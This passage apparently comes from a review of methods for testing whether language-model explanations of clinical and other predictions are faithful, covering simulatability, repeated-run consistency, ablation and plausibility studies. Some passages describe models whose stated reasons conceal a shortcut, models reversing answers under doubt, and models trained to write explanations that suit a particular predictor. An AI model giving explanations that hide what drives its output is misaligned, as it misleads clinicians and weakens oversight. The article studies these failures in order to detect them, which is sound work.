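A weaker predictor can gain more from an explanation. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference remains after normalising, with an NSG of about 34% for Qwen and 23% for Gemini.

The predictors also tended to predict changes that didn't happen. When the model under test gave the same answer to both cases, Qwen wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from reducing these false predictions of change. A tester can check for this by including a rule that always predicts the same answer for both cases. If the rule does as well as a predictor with explanations, the explanations gave the predictor little information about what changes the model's answers.

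The choice of cases can matter even more. NSG fell as the researchers allowed the two cases to differ in more features. On a set of questions about social stereotypes, for which a language model wrote the second cases, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models had scored about 35% on the main datasets.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared seven ways of writing the second question. They used yes-or-no general-knowledge questions and tested both people and language models. With explanations, the stronger of two model judges improved by about 15 points on average and the weaker by about 30.

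But the judges could decline to guess, which counted as an error, and the weaker judge improved mostly by declining less often. In one typical condition, the share of cases where it guessed rose from 56.6% to 91.4%, and its overall accuracy rose from 47.6% to 80.7%. Among the cases where it guessed, accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. About 29 of the 33 points gained in overall accuracy came from guessing more often.

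The 28 human participants predicted 61.4% of GPT-4's answers correctly without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. If doctors responded the same way, explanations would make them much more confident in their predictions of a classifier's decisions, but not noticeably more accurate.

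These participants were students answering general questions, so doctors reading about patients might do better. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely only on model predictors. One of the model judges agreed with the participants' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but those annotators had passed a qualifying test and followed strict rules about what an explanation implies.

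### A good average with a dangerous exception

Mayne and colleagues warn that NSG is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. The chest-pain classifier shows how badly an average can mislead. Suppose a tester uses 1,000 pairs of patients, of which only 20 differ in how the patient arrived. Without explanations, a predictor is right 75% of the time in both groups. With them, it is right for 85% of the 980 ordinary pairs and none of the other 20. Its overall accuracy is then 83.3%, and

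NSG = (0.833 − 0.750) / 0.250 ≈ 0.33.

This would be a good score by the standards of the 18 models, even though the explanations mislead the predictor every time the ambulance matters. If the dataset doesn't record how patients arrived, the test can't find the problem. A hospital should therefore report results separately for each feature that differs, and include pairs that differ in administrative details. Estimating the maximum rate of rare failures takes a separate calculation.

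### Tests by developers

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic stated in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness. According to Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic had retired its cue test because its newer models reliably ignored the cues.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) is a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. It reports that Anthropic's system cards often use tools that interpret a model's internal numbers, but that most of the case studies don't compare the tools' findings with what a reader could learn from the transcript alone.

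The researchers made that comparison with a simulatability test. An automated system found unexpected behaviour in transcripts, edited the prompts, and measured how often the behaviour occurred in 30 new responses. Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether each edit would change the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with one of three interpretability tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of these behaviours were simpler than those in system cards, but still recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive.

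They also trained two Qwen models to predict whether a prompt edit would change their own behaviour. Both became much better at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although their training had included no hints. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and less consistent results. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), by Hase and Potts, also uses simulatability as a training goal. If developers train models this way, testers will need cases and predictors not used in training, because a model could learn to write explanations that suit one predictor.

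## Consistency across repeated runs, paraphrases and models

The simplest way to check an explanation is to run the same record several times, reword it, or give it to a different model, and see whether the answers and reasons agree. These checks can't show which facts in the record the answer depends on, because they leave those facts unchanged. Consistent results can reassure people anyway, because people tend to trust a colleague who gives the same answer for the same reasons every time.

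### Measuring agreement

Bolla and colleagues used all of these checks in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, a study of six models on 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is). Each time, the model wrote out its reasoning, listed three to five key concepts, and chose one of five answers.

Answer consistency is the share of the ten runs that gave the same answer. To compare the reasons, the researchers took every pair of runs, 45 in all, and calculated the Jaccard overlap of the two lists of concepts:

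J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

If one run cites the ECG, age and cholesterol, and another cites the ECG, age and blood pressure, the two runs share two of the four concepts cited, so the overlap is 0.5.

They also compared the full text of the reasoning. A small language model turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts about similar things. If *eᵢ* is the embedding for run *i* of *n*, then

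similarity = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × Σ over pairs *i* < *j* of cos(*eᵢ*, *eⱼ*).

For stability under paraphrase, GPT-4o mini reworded each question in three ways, and the researchers counted how often the answer stayed the same.

| Model | Same answer on repeated runs | Similarity of reasoning text | Overlap of cited concepts | Same answer after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 0.89 | 0.13 | 84% |
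| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 0.83 | 0.03 | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 92% | 0.66 | 0.11 | 86% |
| MiniMax | 91% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 86% |
| MedGemma | 96% | 0.84 | 0.07 | 90% |
| OpenBioLLM | 73% | 0.79 | 0.03 | 49% |

The texts of the reasons look alike on one measure, but the lists of concepts hardly overlap on the other. Two lists of five concepts with one in common have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11, so for most models, two lists from the same model typically shared less than one concept. The most likely reason for the low overlap is that the measure counts different wordings, such as "cardiac anomalies" and "overriding great vessel", as different concepts.

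Embeddings can make the reverse mistake and treat opposing reasons as similar. "The ECG is abnormal, so the risk is high" and "The ECG is normal, so the risk is low" are about the same subject and share most of their words. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) had a person rate how much each of 192 edits interfered with a line of reasoning. Embedding distance had almost no correlation with those ratings (−0.06 for edits to the reasoning and −0.10 for edits to the question). Ratings from a language model that saw the question and the rating criteria had a correlation of 0.89 for both types of edit. The study tested edits, not repeated explanations, but the result is a good reason to have a person or a language model compare the reasons.

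Newer models still vary on some cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 50 written cases, giving each model every case three times. All three runs agreed for 78% of cases with Claude Opus 4.8, 94% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 96% with Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant. For 3 of the 25 emergencies, at least one of Claude's answers didn't send the patient to the emergency department.

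A model's total score can stay stable across repeated runs even when many of its answers change. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, the now obsolete GPT-3.5 scored between 60% and 62% on five attempts at the same exam, but 21% to 33% of its answers changed from one attempt to the next.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that repeated runs are still necessary when the temperature is set to 0. It also warns about caching, in which a service stores its reply and returns the same text when the question is repeated. A tester could mistake this for perfect consistency.

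### A stable shortcut with a stable explanation

Suppose a new version of the chest-pain classifier labels patients HIGH if they came by ambulance and LOW otherwise, in every run. It always explains a HIGH label by citing the ECG and the patient's age.

This model can pass every one of these checks even though its explanations never mention arrival by ambulance, the only thing that determines its label. Its answer consistency is 100%, and the overlap of its cited concepts is 1. The wording of its explanations hardly varies, so their embeddings are nearly identical. A paraphrase might change "arrived by ambulance" to "brought in by paramedics", but the label stays HIGH because the fact is the same. A second model trained on similar hospital records may have learned the same shortcut, in which case the two models will also agree.

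GPT-3.5 came close to this when Matton and colleagues had it choose between two nursing candidates. Its explanations never mentioned gender, and they cited traits and skills about as often after the candidates' genders were swapped (83% of the time) as before.

Repetition doesn't correct a systematic error in the answers either. In tests of *ALLMTS* (2026), a medical triage system, an unaided language model rated the urgency of 50 cases ten times each. It was right every time on 28 cases and wrong every time on 12, so a majority vote would have corrected none of those 12. When the model was wrong, it mostly kept choosing the same label, which was too urgent.

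A classifier that ignores the record and labels everyone HIGH will give the same answer under every paraphrase. Le and colleagues therefore measure both whether the answer stays the same after edits that shouldn't matter and whether it changes after edits that should.

### Fewer than a quarter of cited concepts changed the answer

Bolla and colleagues also ran an ablation test. They removed each concept a model had cited, asked the question again, and counted the concept as causal if the answer changed. They scored each question by the share of cited concepts that counted as causal. Overall, 23.3% did, although the scores they report for the individual models average 25%.

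The score was lower for correct answers (0.212) than for incorrect ones (0.398). It was also lower for questions that a model answered more consistently (a correlation of −0.466 across the 900 combinations of model and question). Both results seem paradoxical. The researchers conclude that a model that always gives the same answer may be relying on a stable shortcut, and that hospitals shouldn't choose models by answer consistency alone.

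The ambulance example shows that the recommendation is sound. The correlation is much weaker evidence for it than it appears, because the test counts every changed answer as an effect of removing the concept.

### How many answers would have changed anyway

The original chest-pain classifier answers HIGH in 80% of runs. If a tester runs the identical record twice, the answers will differ when the first is HIGH and the second LOW, or the other way round:

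0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

So 32% of pairs of runs disagree even though nobody has edited anything. If an explanation cited five concepts that had no effect, and a tester removed each one in turn and reran the model once, an average of 1.6 of them would appear causal. The explanation would score 0.32, above the six real models' average of 0.233. A classifier that answers HIGH in every run would score 0 for the same five concepts.

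This alone would produce a negative correlation between answer consistency and the ablation score. It would also raise the scores of incorrect answers, because models are usually less sure of them.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. For a given average consistency, disagreement is least likely if most questions are perfectly stable and a few are toss-ups, and most likely if every question is equally unstable and the stray answers are spread evenly over the other four options. The table assumes the ablation runs used the same sampling settings as the repeated runs.

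| Model | Answer consistency | Answers expected to change by chance | Answers that changed after removing a cited concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 8–15% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 17–30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 92% | 8–15% | 33% |
| MiniMax | 91% | 9–17% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 96% | 4–8% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 73% | 27–45% | 28% |

Chance could account for every changed answer from GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM. For the other three models, removing the cited concepts clearly changed answers more often than chance would. MedGemma was the most consistent model, yet its answers changed about three times as often as chance would predict. OpenBioLLM was the least consistent, and there is no sign that its cited concepts affected its answers. After accounting for chance, the comparison between models does not support the idea that more consistent models give less faithful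 explanations.

The correlation also appears within each model, ranging from −0.32 to −0.65, and chance may not explain all of that. Two other explanations do not require a hidden shortcut. Removing real evidence is more likely to change a model's answer when the model is closely split between two answers. Easy questions also often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one changes nothing. MiniMax's score was 0.035 on the easiest questions and 0.382 on the hardest.

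### Two concepts that weren't in the case

The paper's worked example suggests that chance affected the scores. The patient is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o mini answered that the baby would have low parathyroid hormone and cited five concepts: her unusual features, her heart defect, her mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism.

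The explanation scored 3/5 because removing the heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome or hypoparathyroidism changed the answer. But the case as printed mentions neither DiGeorge syndrome, which was the diagnosis the model had inferred, nor hypoparathyroidism, which is another name for the finding it had chosen as its answer. If the text contained neither term, removing them left the question unchanged, and the answer changed by chance. If the procedure deleted the matching answer option instead, the model had to pick a different one. In either case, these two changes aren't evidence that the model used the concepts it cited, and without them the score is 1/5.

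GPT-4o mini's answer to this question was unstable anyway, since one of the three paraphrases also changed it. The researchers describe the clinical content as identical, but that paraphrase, as printed, has "distinct facial features" where the original names the small jaw and cleft palate. Some of the measured sensitivity to wording may therefore be due to lost information.

### Rerunning the unedited record

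The remedy is to rerun the unedited record as many times as the edited one and report how often the output changes for each. Bolla and colleagues already had ten runs of every question, so they could have calculated the rate for unedited records without further runs. Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue against treating the output of a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness.

In the chest-pain case, the control rate is 32%. The next table shows what a tester would find by repeatedly comparing one run on the original record with one run on the edited record.

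| Concept altered | HIGH rate afterwards | Pairs of answers that differ | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol | 80% | 32% | 0 |
| Age | 75% | 35% | 3 points |
| ECG finding | 70% | 38% | 6 points |
| Arrival by ambulance | 30% | 62% | 30 points |

Subtracting the control correctly gives cholesterol no effect, but it shrinks the other effects. The ambulance changes the HIGH rate by 50 points, but the subtraction gives 30. If *p* is the HIGH rate before the edit and *q* is the rate after it, the subtraction gives (*p* − *q*)(2*p* − 1). For a patient the model labels HIGH exactly half the time, this is always zero, even if the edit makes the model answer HIGH in every run. Comparing the two HIGH rates directly is therefore better, as Matton and colleagues did with 50 runs per version.

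Rerunning the record shows whether an edit had an effect, but not whether the concept was responsible, because any edit also changes the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA questions in which gender wasn't clinically relevant, and a small DeepSeek model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, changing about as many words, the model changed 14.1%. A larger model changed 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but probably real difference.

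They also reanalysed triage experiments with edits to the patient's gender and writing style. Of 24 effects, 14 exceeded the model's variation between identical runs, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase of similar size. The paraphrase has to be of similar size because larger edits change more answers. On one triage question, the rate of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of words paraphrased rose from 5% to 60%.

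This control can be too strict. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase of a medical record may shift its meaning slightly. Such a shift raises the threshold a real effect has to exceed, so a concept that falls below the threshold might still influence the prediction.

### The direction of the changes

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of emergency patients at temperature 0, then swapped the patient's name and gender in 9,346 records. Gemini-3-Flash changed 11.7% of its ratings. When the researchers reran 499 unedited records, only 2 ratings changed, so random variation between runs does not seem to explain the result. But they reran the records on only one model, and through a different online service from the main test. The direction of the changes can also show an effect that is not apparent from their number.

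Another of their conditions is an unintended control for the other models. They removed the name, age and gender from both records in each pair, which by their description should have left two identical texts. DeepSeek-V3.1 still rated the two records differently in 11.9% of these pairs, compared with 12.0% after the gender swap. Nemotron-3-Super did so in 63.5% of them, compared with 43.8% after the swap. If the texts were identical, these models' ratings were far from repeatable even at a temperature of 0.

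Gender affected DeepSeek's ratings, although those rates alone don't show it. After the gender swap, DeepSeek gave the less urgent rating to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man. Random changes should go either way equally often, and the ratio was 1.00 when the identifying details were removed. An explanation that cited only vital signs would have left out this effect.

### When different models agree

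Across the 15 pairs of models in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, the two models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8% on average. Bolla and colleagues infer that models can agree on an answer while reasoning very differently. Hospitals might still feel safer if they ask a second model and it agrees with the first.

However, repeated runs of the same model overlapped by about 7% on average, so the 8.8% overlap between different models can't be evidence that they reason differently. It probably reflects the same problem with wording as before. To support the claim, a tester would have to match concepts by meaning and show that two models overlap less than two runs of one model do.

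Even real differences in the cited reasons might be harmless, because a case can contain several good reasons for the same answer. Agreement would also be weak evidence that the cited reasons caused the predictions, because models learn from much of the same text and can easily share both a shortcut and the textbook explanation that conceals it.

### Irrelevant details in psychiatric risk scores

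A tester can also add facts that shouldn't matter and check whether the risk score changes. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026) invented 50 patients with 15 relevant features each, such as diagnosis, depression score and hours of sleep. They then added up to 50 details like eye color and favorite season, five at a time. Four models scored the risk of hospitalization for each version of each patient five times under each of four prompts, for 44,000 runs in total.

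According to the abstract, the irrelevant details significantly increased predicted risk and variability for all models and prompts. In the detailed results, however, scores moved further from the baseline as details accumulated in only 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, or 8 by the paper's stricter threshold. GPT-4o mini was affected under every prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash under only one.

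The researchers also report that the first five details caused the largest shift, but chance may be responsible for much of this. They measured the absolute difference between two averages of five scores, which is almost never exactly zero. If single scores for a patient have a standard deviation of *s*, then two batches of five runs on the same unchanged profile will differ by about

*s* × √(2/5) × √(2/π) ≈ 0.5*s*.

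The baseline's difference from itself is zero by definition, so the first step includes all of this random variation and the later steps add little more. A second batch of runs on the unchanged profile would have shown how much to subtract. The continuing rise for GPT-4o mini and Llama is better evidence of a real effect, though some of the added details were not clearly irrelevant. A psychiatrist might well ask about exercise, relationship status and skipping breakfast, which were among them.

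The explanations are the most worrying part. When asked to state how much each feature contributed to the score, the models gave clinical-sounding reasons for trivial features. In one explanation, being bilingual lowered the patient's score by 0.5 as a "potential protective factor for cognitive reserve". In another, having a driver's license raised the score by 0.5 as a possible barrier to getting care, although that reason would make more sense for someone without a license. The size and even the direction of these contributions varied between patients.

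Panda and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the stated contributions matched the real ones. Two of the four prompts required the contributions to add up exactly, which may have led the models to make up numbers for features that had no effect. Removing the license from the profile and running the model again would show whether the license raised the score or the model only wrote that it did.

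### Asking "are you sure?"

Doctors are more likely to question a model's answer than to run the model ten times. *A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation*, presented at ICLR 2026, tested how language models respond to doubt. The models explained predictions of whether hospital patients would die and stated whether they agreed with those predictions. When the researchers then expressed doubt, models trained mainly to follow instructions often reversed their position. Reasoning models did so less often.

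If a model reverses its prediction after a doctor doubts it, the reversal doesn't prove that the first explanation was unfaithful, because the doubt is new information and may have caused the second answer. Researchers can check whether the second explanation mentions the doubt. If it instead attributes the change to the patient's blood pressure, which the model had from the start, it leaves out the new information.

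In the pilot, the models also relied heavily on the predictions they received and much less on the patients' real outcomes. The pilot describes this as reducing faithfulness, which seems mistaken, because an explanation of a prediction should follow the prediction even when it is wrong.

### What variation in the reasons can show

A model's explanations can vary even when its answer doesn't. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studies models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. When the researchers changed how they asked for the explanation, ChatGPT-5's rankings of feature importance had an average rank correlation of about 0.6, so roughly one pair of features in five switched order.

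How much a disagreement between runs matters depends on when the model writes its explanation. Suppose two runs both label a patient HIGH, but one explanation cites only the ECG and the other cites only age. If the model answered first and did no hidden reasoning, the record and the answer were the same in both runs, so the explanations differ only by chance in the writing. They can't both be complete, and a doctor who sees one can't tell what the other would have cited. If the model reasoned first, each run may have reached HIGH in a different way, and both explanations could be faithful to their own runs.

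Knowing how much the answer varies is useful to a hospital, whatever the cause. A patient whom the model labels HIGH in 80% of runs is a borderline case for that model, but an explanation from one of those runs will give reasons only for HIGH. Reporting the 80% next to the explanation would at least warn the doctor that the case is borderline.

Consistent answers also mean that the other tests need fewer runs. If a model labels a patient HIGH in all of 50 runs, there is little random variation, so a few runs with the ambulance detail removed are enough to reveal a large effect.

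## What ratings of plausibility can and cannot show

Most of the tests so far involve running a model many times. Asking a cardiologist whether an explanation makes sense is much quicker. The answer is useful, but it measures plausibility, which can't show by itself whether the explanation is faithful.

### Four kinds of rating

Experts usually score qualities such as accuracy and completeness, as the physicians in the study by Afolabi and colleagues did. Lay readers more often rate how helpful or trustworthy an explanation seems. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the two groups can judge the same text differently. Technical terms may convince a patient, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed or that the model invented a finding.

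A program can also compare the explanation with a reference explanation written by an expert. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that experts often explain the same decision differently, so using a single reference penalises valid alternatives. The comparison can also give far too high a score to text that explains nothing. In *LExT*, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) used a reference explanation about morphine for heart attack pain. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a blank explanation scored 0.31, and the sentence "If you were a chatbot, how would you respond?" scored 0.46.

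The cheapest option is to use a language model as the judge. It can recognise the same reason in different words, but it reads the same text as a human rater and has no more information about what caused the prediction.

### Two classifiers with the same explanation

A rater sees the case *x*, the answer *y* and the explanation *e*, so the rating has the form

rating = *R*(*x*, *y*, *e*).

Two models that give the same answer and the same explanation for a case must get the same plausibility rating, even if they reached the answer for different reasons.

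Suppose classifier A bases its label on the ECG and the patient's age, and classifier B bases its label only on whether the patient came by ambulance. An elderly patient with an abnormal ECG arrives by ambulance. Both classifiers output HIGH and write, "The risk is high because of the abnormal ECG and the patient's age."

| Version of the record | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | HIGH | HIGH |
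| Normal ECG and a young patient | LOW | HIGH |
| Arrival by taxi | HIGH | LOW |

The explanation is faithful for model A but not for model B. A hundred cardiologists, or a perfect language-model judge, would give it the same rating for both models if they saw only the original record. Only the other two rows of the table show the difference, and getting those rows requires running the models again.

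A cardiologist who read hundreds of B's explanations might notice that taxi patients always get LOW. But that would involve comparing the model's decisions across cases, which is closer to a simulatability test than to a plausibility rating.

The evidence for treating plausibility as an indirect sign of faithfulness is poor. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found almost no correlation between how plausible people thought an explanation was and how well it predicted the model's other answers.

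*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes a similar argument about language models that explain human choices. Wang asks whether a weaker rival could produce the same evidence, such as a predictor followed by a narrator that is given the predicted choice and writes psychologically convincing reasons for it. If the narrator's reasons are as plausible as the language model's, plausibility is no evidence that the language model's reasons identify the source of the decision.

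Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) made a similar comparison in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. DeepSeek R1 answered difficult science and maths problems, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, then wrote arguments that R1's answers were correct. In 83.0% of responses, participants said that V3's arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning. V3's arguments only supported an answer that R1 had already given, although R1's own reasoning may not have been faithful either.

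Palod and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw an unfaithful explanation on its own trusted the response as much as people who saw a genuine one.

### What explanations do to people's decisions

A convincing explanation would be less of a problem if people still noticed when the prediction was wrong. Several recent experiments tested whether they do by giving some participants AI advice with an explanation and others advice alone.

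In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the time. Palod and colleagues showed 125 high-school graduates eight problems each, four with right answers and four with wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

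| Task and type of explanation | Wrong advice rejected without an explanation | Wrong advice rejected with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology, step-by-step reasoning | 69–75% | 70% |
| Radiology, five diagnoses with reasons | 69–75% | 20–37% |
| Used-car prices | 40% | 38% |
| Science problems, the model's own reasoning | 46% | 46% |
| Science problems, argument for the answer | 46% | 42% |
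| Science problems, arguments for and against | 46% | 53% |
| LSAT questions | 28% | 48% |

The radiology ranges cover cases with correct explanations and cases with incorrect ones. The LSAT figures include only participants who went on to answer correctly.

In the car study, explanations improved overall accuracy because people followed correct advice more often. People rejected wrong advice no more often than they did without explanations. In the radiology study, step-by-step reasoning also improved overall accuracy but made little difference to how often people rejected wrong advice.

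Spitzer and colleagues say step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. But the two groups rejected wrong diagnoses about equally often, so catching more errors probably doesn't explain the difference in accuracy.

The model's own diagnoses were also better when it reasoned step by step (80% correct, against 75%). When the researchers kept only cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every group, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for the model's errors, so it may have helped somewhat.

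Radiologists did much worse with the list of five diagnoses, rejecting its top suggestion only 20–37% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers suggest this may be because five named options look like a complete set. But the model made different errors in each format, so some of the gap may come from differences between the cases.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their data only partly support this. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 60% to 74–75%, while acceptance of wrong answers rose by 4 points with one-sided arguments and not at all with the model's reasoning. Each figure is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. The apparent benefit of showing arguments both for and against an answer could also be chance, but it deserves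 a larger test.

The LSAT result is the clearest evidence that explanations can do more than persuade. Participants accepted more of the correct predictions (89%, up from 63%) and recovered from more of the wrong ones. This may be because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the argument against the text. A doctor who reads that a patient is at high risk because of age and an abnormal ECG can use the record to check both facts, but not to check whether together they justify a risk of 80%.

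### Clinicians who saw a wrong answer

Other medical studies give reasons for caution, though most cannot isolate the effect of the explanation. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a system that answers dermatology questions and cites sources. Across 736 decisions, 46 physicians answered first on their own and again after seeing the system's answer and sources, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

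In 48 of those decisions, the physician had been right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the citations supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, and a physician already persuaded by the answer may have been more inclined to see support in the source.

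In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 28 physicians diagnose five patients each, first alone, then after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and finally after seeing its reasoning. The model helped the less experienced physicians. But when it had missed the right diagnosis, physicians often did no better than before, or did worse, so seeing its reasoning didn't reliably protect them from its errors.

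*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even when it came with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. These explanations were visual, as *AI Consilium* (2026) notes, so the result may not apply to written ones.

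Experts seem somewhat harder to mislead. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments in which language models' explanations made lay people more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

People's ratings are also a poor guide to these effects. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, even though they followed wrong advice far more often with one of them. In Sun's experiment on checking factual claims, the type of explanation changed how useful people found it but made no detectable difference to how often they relied on wrong predictions. A hospital would therefore learn little about which explanation format is safest by asking its doctors which one they like best.

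### Reasons that a lawyer rejects

An implausible explanation can still be faithful. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a small language model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. They then used two methods to extract the passages behind each prediction. MaRC looks for a short set of passages that preserves the prediction when kept and weakens it when removed. ISR tries several feature-attribution methods on each case and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

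For ten cases, a legal expert read only the extracted passages and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. The expert answered no to both questions in nine cases for ISR and seven for MaRC. Many passages were fragments such as "stated that, based" or pieces of dates. Another expert, who picked passages by hand, chose whole paragraphs that told a coherent story.

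Yet the model seemed to depend on some of these fragments. The researchers used versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency in which a higher score is better.

| Passages chosen by | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| ISR | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Chance | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Namazov and colleagues describe these scores as strong, which is fair for MaRC but not for ISR's sufficiency. MaRC had an advantage because it selects passages for the same properties the scores measure. When the researchers instead removed the selected words and retrained the model, ISR did better than MaRC.

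If the model really predicts violations from fragments of dates, the lawyer is objecting to the model's reasons. An explanation that reported those reasons would be implausible but very useful, because a court could learn from it not to use the model. A well-written legal argument in its place would be more plausible, but the court would no longer see the problem.

The researchers also asked whether language models could replace the expert. Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, all now old, judged the 30 sets of passages from the two methods and the human. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

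κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, and even the best had a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.71. Newer models might do better. Only one expert judged the passages, so it is unclear how closely a second lawyer would have agreed, and even the four who wrote the guidelines had to work through twelve pilot cases to settle their disagreements. But a model that always agreed with the expert would still only reproduce an opinion about the text.

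### Merging the two qualities into one score

Shailya and colleagues measure plausibility and faithfulness separately, then combine them into a single score for trustworthiness. If *P* is plausibility and *F* is faithfulness, both from 0 to 1, then

LExT = (*P* + *F*)/2 − (*P* − *F*)² / [2(*P* + *F*)] = 2*PF* / (*P* + *F*).

This is the harmonic mean, which the researchers chose so that a model could not make up for unfaithful explanations just by sounding convincing.

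The harmonic mean of plausibility (*P*) and faithfulness (*F*) succeeds only partly as a combined score, because it doesn't show which of the two is low. A model with *P* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.3 writes convincing explanations that are mostly wrong about its predictions. It scores 0.45, the same as a model with the two values swapped, whose explanations are awkward but mostly right. A hospital should treat these models very differently.

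The LExT score also rises whenever plausibility rises. If faithfulness stays at 0.4 while plausibility goes from 0.6 to 0.9, the score increases from 0.48 to 0.55. The explanations are no more faithful than before, but they get a higher trustworthiness score because readers are more likely to believe them.

Plausibility is the average of correctness and consistency, but consistency is always high. It is 1 minus the variance in how closely repeated explanations match the reference, and the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, so consistency can't fall below 0.75. In one published example, the similarity fell from 0.87 to 0.32 as the explanation turned into gibberish. A model that alternated evenly between those two results would still score about 0.93 for consistency. All six models scored at least 0.96, which raised every model's plausibility score. On questions about pain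 treatment, Meditron scored only 0.33 for correctness but 0.66 for plausibility.

Faithfulness is supposed to combine three tests:

- **Question answering:** the model says whether its explanation answers questions that a larger model generated from it.
- **Counterfactual stability:** the larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the tester checks whether the model changes its answer to match.
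- **Contextual faithfulness:** the model names five important keywords, and the tester checks whether it answers "unknown" after their removal.

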